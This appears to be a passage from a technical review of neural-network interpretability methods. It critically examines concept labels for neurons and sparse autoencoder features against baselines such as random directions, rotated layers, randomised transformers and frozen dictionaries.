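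A worse outcome is that a related concept passes the cut-off instead. This probably happened to the unit that people called "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection called "crosswalk". A crosswalk is made of parallel stripes, so the label fits some of what activates the unit, but it suggests that the network has learned something about roads. Such disagreements can also occur when the concept is on the list. People labelled another unit in the same layer "windows", which is one of Broden's concepts, but Network Dissection labelled it "chequered".

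Repeating the procedure won't reveal that a concept is missing from the list. The guarantees that Yan and colleagues give for sets of likely labels assume that the right concept is on the list. If it isn't, all 100 resamples could produce the same wrong label, "crosswalk".

Adding concepts increases sampling error only slightly. In the formula above, going from 1,000 to 20,000 concepts widens the margin by 13 per cent. But a longer list may contain many concepts that networks barely distinguish. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on an image network's activations to recognise each Broden concept, and most did much worse than classifiers for whole scenes. They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. However, many Broden concepts have few images, so some of the classifiers may have done badly because they had too few examples.

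La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user write the list of concepts. A segmentation model marks where each concept appears in the photographs, and the usual search then finds the best logical formula. A user who suspects that a unit responds to horizontal lines can add the phrase and run the search again, without paying anyone to annotate thousands of photographs. On ADE20k, the labels scored about as well as those based on human annotations. For the highest band of activations, the average IoU was 0.079, against 0.070 with human annotations. The higher score doesn't show that the labels are better, because the IoU with the segmentation model's outlines can be high even where the outlines are wrong.

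The method removes the need for annotation, but the user still has to think of the right concepts. The segmentation model gives each pixel the most likely concept on the user's list, so if "horse" is missing, the pixels of a horse will go to some other concept.

A person or model writing labels in free text can use any phrase, but in practice people often give different units the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines the labels that people wrote for 722 SAE features in an earlier project. There were only 235 different labels, and 101 features had the label "plural nouns". About 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other.

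Shared labels can be correct, since the features come from several layers and features in different layers may all respond to plural nouns. But 101 features are unlikely to respond to exactly the same words in the same contexts, so the label probably leaves out what distinguishes them. Someone labelling in free text can write "plural nouns after a number", but will do so only if the examples show this restriction. Similarly, CLIP-Dissect's large vocabulary didn't prevent the label "zebra" for a probable stripe detector, because more words help only if the dataset contains stripes without zebras.

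### Sparse autoencoder features on new data

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) examined whether SAE features behave the same way on new data. They looked for features of Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question is answerable, and tested them on several datasets of such questions. The features transferred inconsistently. Classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than the SAE features on the kind of data used to train them, but their results on other datasets also varied widely, so the inconsistency is not unique to SAEs.

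In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) changed the language of a text and kept its meaning. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and features from SAEs trained on Gemma 3 27B. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory where language models write labels from top-activating examples. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. A difference in a feature's activation between the two versions therefore can't come from the meaning or the choice of words.

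For each sentence, Karne selected the features that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian version. A language model then removed features whose labels described the form of the text rather than its content. The table shows how often the remaining features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
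|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed about four times as often on Serbian as on reworded English, and 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin Serbian. One feature, labelled "political leaders", was active on every version of a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries except the Cyrillic one. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text the model saw most in training, since Serbian makes up less than 0.3 per cent of web pages and more of it is in the Latin alphabet. The order of the results fits this explanation, but the study doesn't test it.

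The gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because the features were selected for being active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but not the Serbian one. Karne acknowledges this and treats the gap as an upper limit. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem.

The study counts a feature as active only if it fires on the last token of the sentence. A feature for athletes could respond to the Serbian word for "skier" and still count as a failure if its activation had faded by the end. The results were also statistically indistinguishable whether or not Karne kept the features whose labels described form. The failure rates are therefore better evidence of how features respond to translation than of how good their labels are. They count against a label only if it is read as covering the concept in every language, which is probably how a reader would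 take "political leaders".

Neither study repeats the BERT experiment for SAE features, which would mean relabelling the same features from the top examples of each of several corpora and comparing the labels. Karne proposes a remedy close to this, drawing the top-activating examples from several languages. As the BERT activations show, a separate list for each language would be safer, because one language could otherwise fill all the top places.

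## Random directions as a baseline

Annotators found patterns in the top sentences of random directions in BERT about as often as in those of its neurons (82 and 80 per cent respectively), so a common theme among a unit's top examples may not show that the unit is special. To check, researchers label a random direction in the same layer by the same procedure as the unit, with the same probe dataset, cut-offs and score. They usually generate the direction by drawing one weight per neuron from a normal distribution and scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1.

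If labels fit units much better than they fit random directions, the concepts are aligned with the units, and it makes sense to study the layer one unit at a time. If labels fit random directions just as well, a shared theme in a unit's top-activating examples does not distinguish the unit from a random direction.

Even then, the layer may represent the concept. Suppose a layer has two units. Dogs activate both at 5, lawns activate only the first at 7, and sofas activate only the second at 7. Neither unit ranks dogs first, but their sum is 10 for dogs and 7 for lawns and sofas, so a later layer can easily pick out the dogs.

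The random directions come from a trained network, so this test can't show whether training was necessary. Testing that requires a comparison with an untrained network.

### Comparing top images by eye

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images with the highest activation on single units to those with the highest activation in random directions. They used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and searched images outside each network's training set. They printed a few rows of images of each kind and judged that the images in every row shared a theme. One unit responded to a "lower round stroke", for instance, and one random direction to a "lower left loop".

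"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concludes that random directions are "semantically indistinguishable" from units, and that the meaning lies in the layer's space of activations rather than in its units. The paper gives no count or score, and it did not use outside raters, who could have judged the rows of images without knowing which came from units and which from random directions. Themes are also easy to find in images of digits. The top images for the "lower round stroke" were 0s, 5s and 6s, which all curve at the bottom, and many other sets of digits share a stroke.

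The result is good evidence that coherent top images don't distinguish a unit from a random direction, but much weaker evidence that units and random directions are equally meaningful, because the comparison covers only the top few images. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of inspection doesn't explain what happens on other inputs.

### Rotating a whole layer

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison using Network Dissection instead of a viewer. They considered two explanations for units that match concepts. One was that most directions match concepts, so any other set of axes would match them as well as the units do. The other was that such matches are rare and training had aligned concepts with individual units, so a different set of axes should do worse. They took the first explanation as the default because of the 2013 result.

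They tested this on the 256 channels of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They drew a random rotation Q, which replaces the 256 units with 256 new directions at right angles to one another, each a mix of all the units. Rotation preserves distances, so photographs with similar activations before it still have similar activations afterwards.

A rotation also loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it. Let f be the part of the network up to conv5 and g the part after it, so that the output is g(f(x)). The rotated layer holds Qf(x). If the next layer first applies the reverse rotation Qᵀ, the output is

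g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The two networks therefore produce the same output for every photograph. But when Bau and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the rotated layer, they found 80 per cent fewer unique detectors.

They also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation Q). For example, if Q turned a plane by 90 degrees, Q^0.5 would turn it by 45. The number of unique detectors fell as α rose, which one would expect if the matches depend on how close each direction is to an original unit.

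This shows that a typical direction in the layer matches Broden's concepts less well than a unit does. The layer as a whole could still hold the concepts, since the rotated layer contains the same information. Something lines up the concepts with the units, but this result doesn't show what.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which started with more. To test whether a network can learn from rotated activations, they froze the scene network's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it, so the later layers evidently don't need units that people can name.

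A count of unique detectors leaves out several things that matter here:

- It ignores duplicates. If 100 units pass the IoU cut-off with 50 different labels, and 60 directions pass after the rotation with 10 different labels, the count falls by 80 per cent although the number of labelled units falls by only 40 per cent.
- It ignores the size of each change. A drop in IoU from 0.05 to 0.03 can remove a detector, while a drop from 0.30 to 0.05 removes nothing.
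- It misses any direction that responds to something coherent outside Broden's list.

The 80 per cent is therefore strong evidence of a difference, but not a measure of how much less interpretable a typical direction is.

### Why a layer might favour its own axes

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a layer's axes a privileged basis if something in the network's design sets them apart from other directions. The usual cause is an operation applied to each unit separately, such as ReLU.

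A small example shows why a rotation before ReLU makes a difference. Suppose a layer has two units, and two inputs give them the values (3, −2) and (3, −5). ReLU turns both into (3, 0), so later layers can't distinguish the inputs. Now rotate the values by 45 degrees before applying ReLU:

| Input | Before rotation | After ReLU | After rotation | After rotation and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −2) | (3, 0) | (3.5, 0.7) | (3.5, 0.7) |
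| B | (3, −5) | (3, 0) | (5.7, −1.4) | (5.7, 0) |

The two inputs now give different results. No fixed set of weights after ReLU could reproduce this from the unrotated layer, because it would have to map (3, 0) to two different outputs. Swapping the units or doubling their values avoids this problem because each operation gives the same result whether it is done before or after ReLU.

Godfrey and colleagues, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number are the only kinds of change that can be moved from before a ReLU to after it. Neither mixes units together. When they applied a change before a ReLU in a small image classifier and then retrained the later layers, random rotations reduced accuracy more than reordering and rescaling did. Zhou and colleagues found almost no loss of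 accuracy because they rotated the activations after the ReLU, where the next layer can undo the rotation.

A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with units, but *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that it doesn't guarantee this. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) hypothesizes that the most interpretable units are those that are active while the others are inactive.

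Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the rotation experiment on three ImageNet classifiers. They measured the share of units that passed Network Dissection's IoU cut-off, which avoids the problem of duplicates. The share fell as the rotation increased in an ordinary ResNet-50. They trained a second ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each residual block (a group of layers whose output the network adds to a running total). Its accuracy was still 76.1 per cent, but rotation no longer reduced the share. The share rose with rotation in a ConvNeXt, which also has no such operation at that point.

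The comparison between the two ResNets is the best evidence here that ReLU causes the advantage of single units, since the networks otherwise have the same design. But both networks without the final operation had far fewer interpretable units on any set of axes, so their share had less room to fall. The rise in the ConvNeXt is also hard to explain. If no axes were special, the share should have stayed about the same, but a rise means that the original units were interpretable less often than random directions. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar rise in a layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet, and call such results surprising.

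### The residual stream of language models

Each layer in a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why the entries of this list, its coordinates, should have no special meaning. Every layer reads and writes through a matrix of learned weights, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

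In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared residual coordinates with random directions, SAE features and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. They mainly used small Pythia models and scored 150 units of each kind. They set negative activations of coordinates and random directions to zero, because SAE features can't be negative. They scored each unit by simulation, as Bills and colleagues had, but GPT-3.5 made the predictions. Each score used five top-activating fragments of text and five random ones.

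The coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. SAE features scored much higher than either in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, the better of the two statistical methods, and in the last layer barely higher than the alternatives. A label that beats a random direction can still be poor. The first five features in layer 1's dictionary scored 0.57, 0.55, 0.33, 0.19 and −0.11.

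Mixing top and random fragments can inflate such scores, so Cunningham and colleagues scored the explanations again on random fragments only. All the scores fell considerably, but SAE features stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. This control puts SAE features at a disadvantage because they are rarely active in random text, so their remaining lead is fairly convincing.

Some of the lead SAE features have over random directions may still come from sparsity rather than meaning. A random direction usually activates at least slightly on a large share of tokens, and a short explanation has to predict all of that variation. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, partly because a learned offset keeps weak activations at zero. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this offset explains the lead and report that it doesn't.

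Residual coordinates are not quite as arbitrary in practice as the theory implies. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes had extreme values. The extreme values disappeared when they rotated the stream at random. After ruling out other causes, they tentatively attributed the values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a small language model with a simpler algorithm that doesn't do this, and found no privileged basis. But even when a coordinate has extreme values, people may still be unable to say what it responds to.

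de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a small advantage in meaning as well. They took known properties of words and sentences, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. For each property, they picked the residual coordinate that correlated with it best, measured the correlation on new inputs, and then did the same after a random rotation. Averaged over 12 language models, the original coordinates did better on all five groups of properties, by between 0.018 and 0.054. Not every model showed the advantage in every group.

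This is compatible with the result of Cunningham and colleagues. De Varda and colleagues took the best of hundreds or thousands of coordinates for each property, whereas Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 150 coordinates, regardless of what they responded to. A few coordinates could match a property unusually well even if a typical one is no easier to label than a random direction. An advantage this small might also go undetected in a sample of 150.

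### Why the results differ

| Study | Where | Operation on each unit, such as ReLU | Measure | Units compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | AlexNet, MNIST network | Yes, in AlexNet | Theme seen in top images | No difference |
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet, conv5 | Yes | Distinct labels above an IoU of 0.04 | Much better |
| Godfrey and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Yes | Share of units above an IoU of 0.04 | Better |
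| Godfrey and colleagues | ResNet-50 without the final ReLU | No | Same | No better |
| Godfrey and colleagues | ConvNeXt | No | Same | Worse |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Residual stream of small Pythia models | No | Prediction score | No difference |
| de Varda and colleagues | Residual stream of 12 language models | No | Correlation of the best coordinate with a known property | Slightly better |

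How units compare with random directions depends mostly on whether the layer has an operation, such as a ReLU, that favours its own axes. In the overlap tests, units do clearly better than random directions in layers with a ReLU, and at most slightly better in layers without such an operation. The BERT activations in which random directions did as well as neurons also come from a residual stream, not directly from a nonlinearity, so that result provides little evidence about neurons that follow one.

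This can't explain why the 2013 result differs from the rotation experiments, because both include an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The difference probably comes from the measures they used. Suppose that each of a layer's 256 units detects a different concept perfectly, and that the dataset has 100 photographs of each concept. Each photograph activates only the unit for its concept and leaves the others at zero. Each unit's 100 activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

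In a random direction, the two largest weights are typically about 0.18 and 0.16. Photographs of the concept with the largest weight can reach an activation of 1.8, while no other photograph can exceed 1.6. About 11 photographs of that concept have activations between 1.6 and 1.8, so the ten strongest images all show the same concept, just as they would for a single unit. But only about 35 of the 128 photographs in the top 0.5 per cent of the dataset show that concept. The IoU is about 0.18, compared with 1 for a single unit.

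A viewer would call the direction as good as the unit, although the direction would have a lower overlap score. Real units often have IoUs of only about 0.05, so a similar drop would leave most random directions below the 0.04 cut-off. One real example is the direction whose top patches seemed to show heads, although it overlapped with "head" less than the best unit did.

A comparison with random directions also can't show that units are the best directions to label. de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation of the coordinates that best matched their properties. On new inputs, the rotated coordinates matched the properties much better than the original ones in all 12 models, and a single rotation fitted to all the properties at once did about as well as separate ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that SAE features, which its raters found easier to interpret than neurons, do not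 correlate strongly with any residual coordinate.

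## Untrained networks and frozen dictionaries as baselines

A random direction in a trained network still depends on a layer shaped by training, so researchers who want to know what training contributed need a baseline with some of the training removed. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they can either train an SAE as usual on a language model with random weights, or keep the trained model and fix part of the SAE at random values.

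| Baseline | Network | What reads the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Trained | Random weights |
| Untrained network | Random | Single neurons, or a trained SAE |
| Frozen dictionary | Trained | An SAE with some parts random |

If the units of an untrained network get labels as good as those of a trained one, a good label is not evidence that training produced the unit. Nor is it evidence that an SAE has found the directions in which the model represents its concepts, if a frozen dictionary does as well as a fully trained one. In both cases, the labels could still be correct.

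### Early comparisons

In the first comparisons, trained networks did clearly better than untrained ones. Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection on an AlexNet with random weights and found far fewer unique detectors in its last convolutional layer than in the same layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes or on ImageNet. Later studies of image networks had similar results. Zhou and colleagues saw most object detectors appear only after thousands of training steps, and the untrained networks that La Rosa and colleagues examined had only default labels, such as lists of colours.

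Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAE features in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would. The test was not blind, because they knew which features came from the shuffled model, but they published the features for others to check.

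### Randomised Pythia models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing five versions of each. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
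|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values | The model's own starting values |
| Control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

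They trained SAEs on the residual stream at various depths, with 64 times as many features as the stream has coordinates and 32 features active on each token. They drew 100 random features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and then scored them, mainly by fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The score was the AUC, so guessing would give 0.5.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection, which tests whole passages instead of marked tokens, showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits the earlier result. Heap and colleagues note that auto-interpretability scores also distinguished Bricken and colleagues' trained one-layer model from its random counterpart.

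The similarity persisted when they trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and when they varied the dictionary size. One of these dictionaries was very small, with only twice as many features as coordinates and four features active per token. It was much worse at rebuilding the model's activations, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. So the score was insensitive to both the SAE's quality and the model's training.

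The control is less informative than it seems. Its embeddings are new noise each time, so almost no information about the text reaches the layers used as input to the SAE, and a label could predict the features only by luck. A score well above 0.5 would have indicated a fault in the scoring. It is therefore only a modest result that the randomised models scored much closer to the trained model than to this control, and the important result is their overlap with the trained model.

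With 100 features per SAE, a small difference could also go unnoticed. Heap and colleagues list the scores of 16 random features from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, which have a standard deviation of 0.11. If that is typical, two averages of 100 features each could differ by about 0.03 by chance in any one layer, though a consistent gap across many layers would still be detectable.

### How many tokens a feature responds to

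The features themselves differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues expected the randomised models to have simpler features, and measured simplicity by how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They took the top-activating examples used to write the label, added up the activation on each token t, and divided by the total to get its share p(t). The spread is the entropy of these shares:

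H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

If all the activation falls on one token, H is 0. It rises as the activation spreads over more tokens, and more evenly.

In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was mostly lower and didn't rise. The 16 features from the trained model, two from each of eight layers, show the trend on a small scale:

| Layers | Average entropy | Average fuzzing score |
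|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8 and 12 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 16, 20, 24 and 28 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The later features are spread across more words and score lower, because a label covering many different words is harder to state and check than "active on the word *black*". Comparing average scores therefore puts the trained model at a disadvantage, since some of the features that training adds are the hardest to label.

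Heap and colleagues print three random features from each of the three randomised versions of the largest model, and each of the nine features activates on the same token in all its top examples. These examples can have nothing in common beyond the token's spelling. One feature, for instance, is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Mississippi, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in the name of the film character Tony Stark. Another is active on "trainers", meaning tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes.

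The written labels can hide this. Llama described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, a first-layer feature was similarly labelled as words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or return, though its examples are surnames such as Kreiger and Kreber. The label still scored 0.96, presumably because a scorer who looks for the letters "re" will usually be right about the marked tokens, even though the label is wrong about their meaning.

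Spread alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. Features from the noise control are spread over many tokens because they have no pattern, such as one with an entropy of 0.56 and a score of 0.50. Spread and score together are stronger evidence. In the randomised models, features with more spread tended to have worse scores, but the trained model also had widely spread features that scored well. One of these, labelled as parts of surnames, had an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90, with examples including Dunham, Jolie and Colman.

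A feature can also be sensitive to meaning while responding mainly to one token. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text, such as mathematics. Such a feature would have an entropy near 0, like the "Stark" feature, although it depends on the surrounding words. Conversely, a feature active on "small", "Small" and "SMALL" would count as spread over three tokens, even though they are variants of one word. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* avoids this by grouping such variants. Among 3.5 million SAE features from five trained models, it finds that single-token features are concentrated in the first layer, which agrees with the rise in entropy that Heap and colleagues found. Entropy is therefore a useful sign of abstraction on average, but a poor test of any single feature. Like the labels, it is also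 limited to the top-activating examples.

### Why random weights preserve the pattern

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that text is already sparse and random layers pass that structure on. Most words, and most topics, are absent from most sentences. Suppose that the input to a layer is

x = Dz + noise

where z is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is the direction for one feature. Multiplying the input by a random weight matrix W gives

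Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The features in z are unchanged, so they are just as sparse. Their directions change from the columns of D to those of WD, and an SAE trained on the output can search for the new directions. This argument covers only multiplication, but when the researchers passed a small artificial dataset through a random network with a ReLU, the data's sparse structure also survived.

The other explanation is that random layers make their input sparser. Heap and colleagues tested this by generating data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and comparing it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They passed both through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. The SAEs trained on the inputs needed much less activity to rebuild the sparse data than to rebuild the noise. The difference was much smaller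 for the outputs, which suggests that the random network produces fairly sparse activations whatever the input. Word embeddings also became easier to rebuild after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more.

The noise control suggests that added sparsity isn't enough to produce good labels. However sparse its activations are, a label has to connect a feature to the text. In a randomised model, this connection comes from the embeddings. Each token has its own embedding, which is the same every time the token occurs, even if it is random.

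An SAE can build a "Stark" feature even from random token embeddings. Suppose the embeddings are random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. Suppose also that a feature projects the stream onto the embedding of "Stark", adds an offset of −0.5 and applies ReLU. Its activation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on "Stark" and zero on any other token, because the sum there is negative. The feature therefore detects "Stark" perfectly in a model that has never been trained. Later layers add their outputs to the stream, but the embedding remains part of the sum, so the token can stay detectable well into the network.

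This may also be why the image networks gave a different result. A token is often a whole word, so a language model's input already contains something close to a concept, which the network only has to pass on. An image network has to combine thousands of pixels before any unit can respond to dogs in general, and there is no reason to expect random weights to combine them in the right way. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues make the related point that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not appear sparsely in the record of a game.

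### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE's encoder determines which inputs activate each feature, and its decoder holds the stored directions. The researchers trained four versions from the same random starting point:

- In the fully trained version, both parts could change freely.
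- In the frozen decoder version, the stored directions stayed at their random starting values.
- In the softly frozen version, each stored direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value could not fall below 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's weights stayed random, and the SAE learned only its activation thresholds and its decoder.

Most of the results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features for a residual stream of 2,304 coordinates. Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 random features from each version, excluding those that were almost never active. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 of its top-activating texts. A detection test then scored the label on 50 texts that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random texts that did not.

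The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the softly frozen one 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). Each average comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown and it is unclear whether even this small difference is real.

Korznikov and colleagues' softly frozen baseline comes much closer than their frozen encoder to matching fully trained SAEs on labels, although they describe their baselines as matching them. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, so its average could be at most about 0.79, even if those features all scored 1 and the rest scored 0.7. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, which means that at least two thirds of its features scored above 0.7. The score therefore distinguishes the frozen encoder from full training.

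The frozen encoder is also the version that matters most for labels, because a label describes which inputs activate a feature, and that depends on the encoder. In the other two versions the encoder was trained, even when the stored directions were completely random, so the labels described the trained part of the SAE. A frozen encoder comes close to the random directions of the previous section, with a learned threshold that keeps each one inactive most of the time. Thirty per cent of such features get fairly good labels, which is in line with what annotators found for random directions in BERT. Korznikov and colleagues give an example labelled as names of sports teams, though they chose it from the best of the 200.

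They also compared the versions on three other measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures that feature's accuracy; guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing replaces some of a word's feature activations with those of another word, for example to change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as the language spoken there.

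| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two baseline scores that the abstract compares with full training, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches full training on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

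Korznikov and colleagues suggest that frozen SAEs do well at probing because their dictionaries are so large. Among 73,728 features, a few will match any given property by chance, and the test picks the best one. This is a plausible reason to distrust sparse probing. Dictionary size can't explain the auto-interpretability scores in the same way, because those are averages over randomly drawn features.

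The editing test is also hard to interpret outside layer 12. On Llama, one frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of 0.50, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type. Because a dictionary that reproduces nothing can score that close to a trained one, the frozen versions' similar scores on that layer are weak evidence of what they learned.

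### How far a softly frozen direction can move

The softly frozen decoder is the strongest challenge to the idea that good scores show successful learning, so it matters how much learning the constraint prevents. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it prevents nearly all learning. The constraint keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, they estimate that the probability of a given true feature direction being that close to any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions through tiny adjustments.

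The probability is tiny, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A stored direction that can't reach the true direction can still move a long way towards it. Let s be the starting direction and t the direction that the SAE would learn if it were free to, both of length 1. In so many dimensions they are almost at right angles. Now take the direction

d = 0.8s + 0.6t

Its length is also 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with s is 0.8, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine similarity with t is 0.6.

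The constraint lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to t can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, at which point t accounts for 36 per cent of its squared length. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A value of 0.6 is about 29 times that and would practically never occur by chance. If the SAE uses the closest to t of its 73,728 starting directions, which would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, it can reach 0.67.

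So a softly frozen dictionary can be partly learned, and its high scores don't show that random directions are enough. The researchers' experiments with stricter limits support this reading for two of their measures. In the table below, the second column gives the highest cosine similarity that a stored direction can have with a learned direction at right angles to the stored direction's starting value. The last row is a frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions as the softly frozen dictionaries. Its scores differ from those in the previous table, where the frozen decoder's starting directions followed the distribution of the model's activations.

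| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine with a learned direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Even the strictest soft limit closes about 60 per cent of the gap in explained variance between a frozen decoder and full training, and most of the gap in editing. Small changes to the stored directions evidently account for a good deal of what is learned. Probing doesn't improve when the directions can move further, perhaps because it uses only the features' activations, which come from the encoder.

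Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after observing the training of an ordinary SAE. A tenth of the way through, its explained variance was 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its stored directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values. They take this as a sign that SAEs succeed without learning new directions. One could equally say that the softly frozen SAE resembles an ordinary SAE early in training, when the ordinary SAE has already learned most of what it needs to reconstruct the activations.

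### What similar scores leave open

Neither study claims that SAE features are meaningless, though readers might conclude this from the report that random transformers score as well as trained ones. Heap and colleagues don't dispute that SAEs capture information from trained models that random ones lack, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a contribution to evaluation standards, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

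Two sets of features can have the same average score and be quite different. Suppose that half of a trained model's features are single-token features that score 0.95, and the other half are more abstract and score 0.77. Suppose that 80 per cent of a random model's features are single-token features that score 0.95, and the rest are noise and score 0.50. Both averages are 0.86, so we can't tell the models apart by average score, although half of the trained model's features have no counterpart in the random one.

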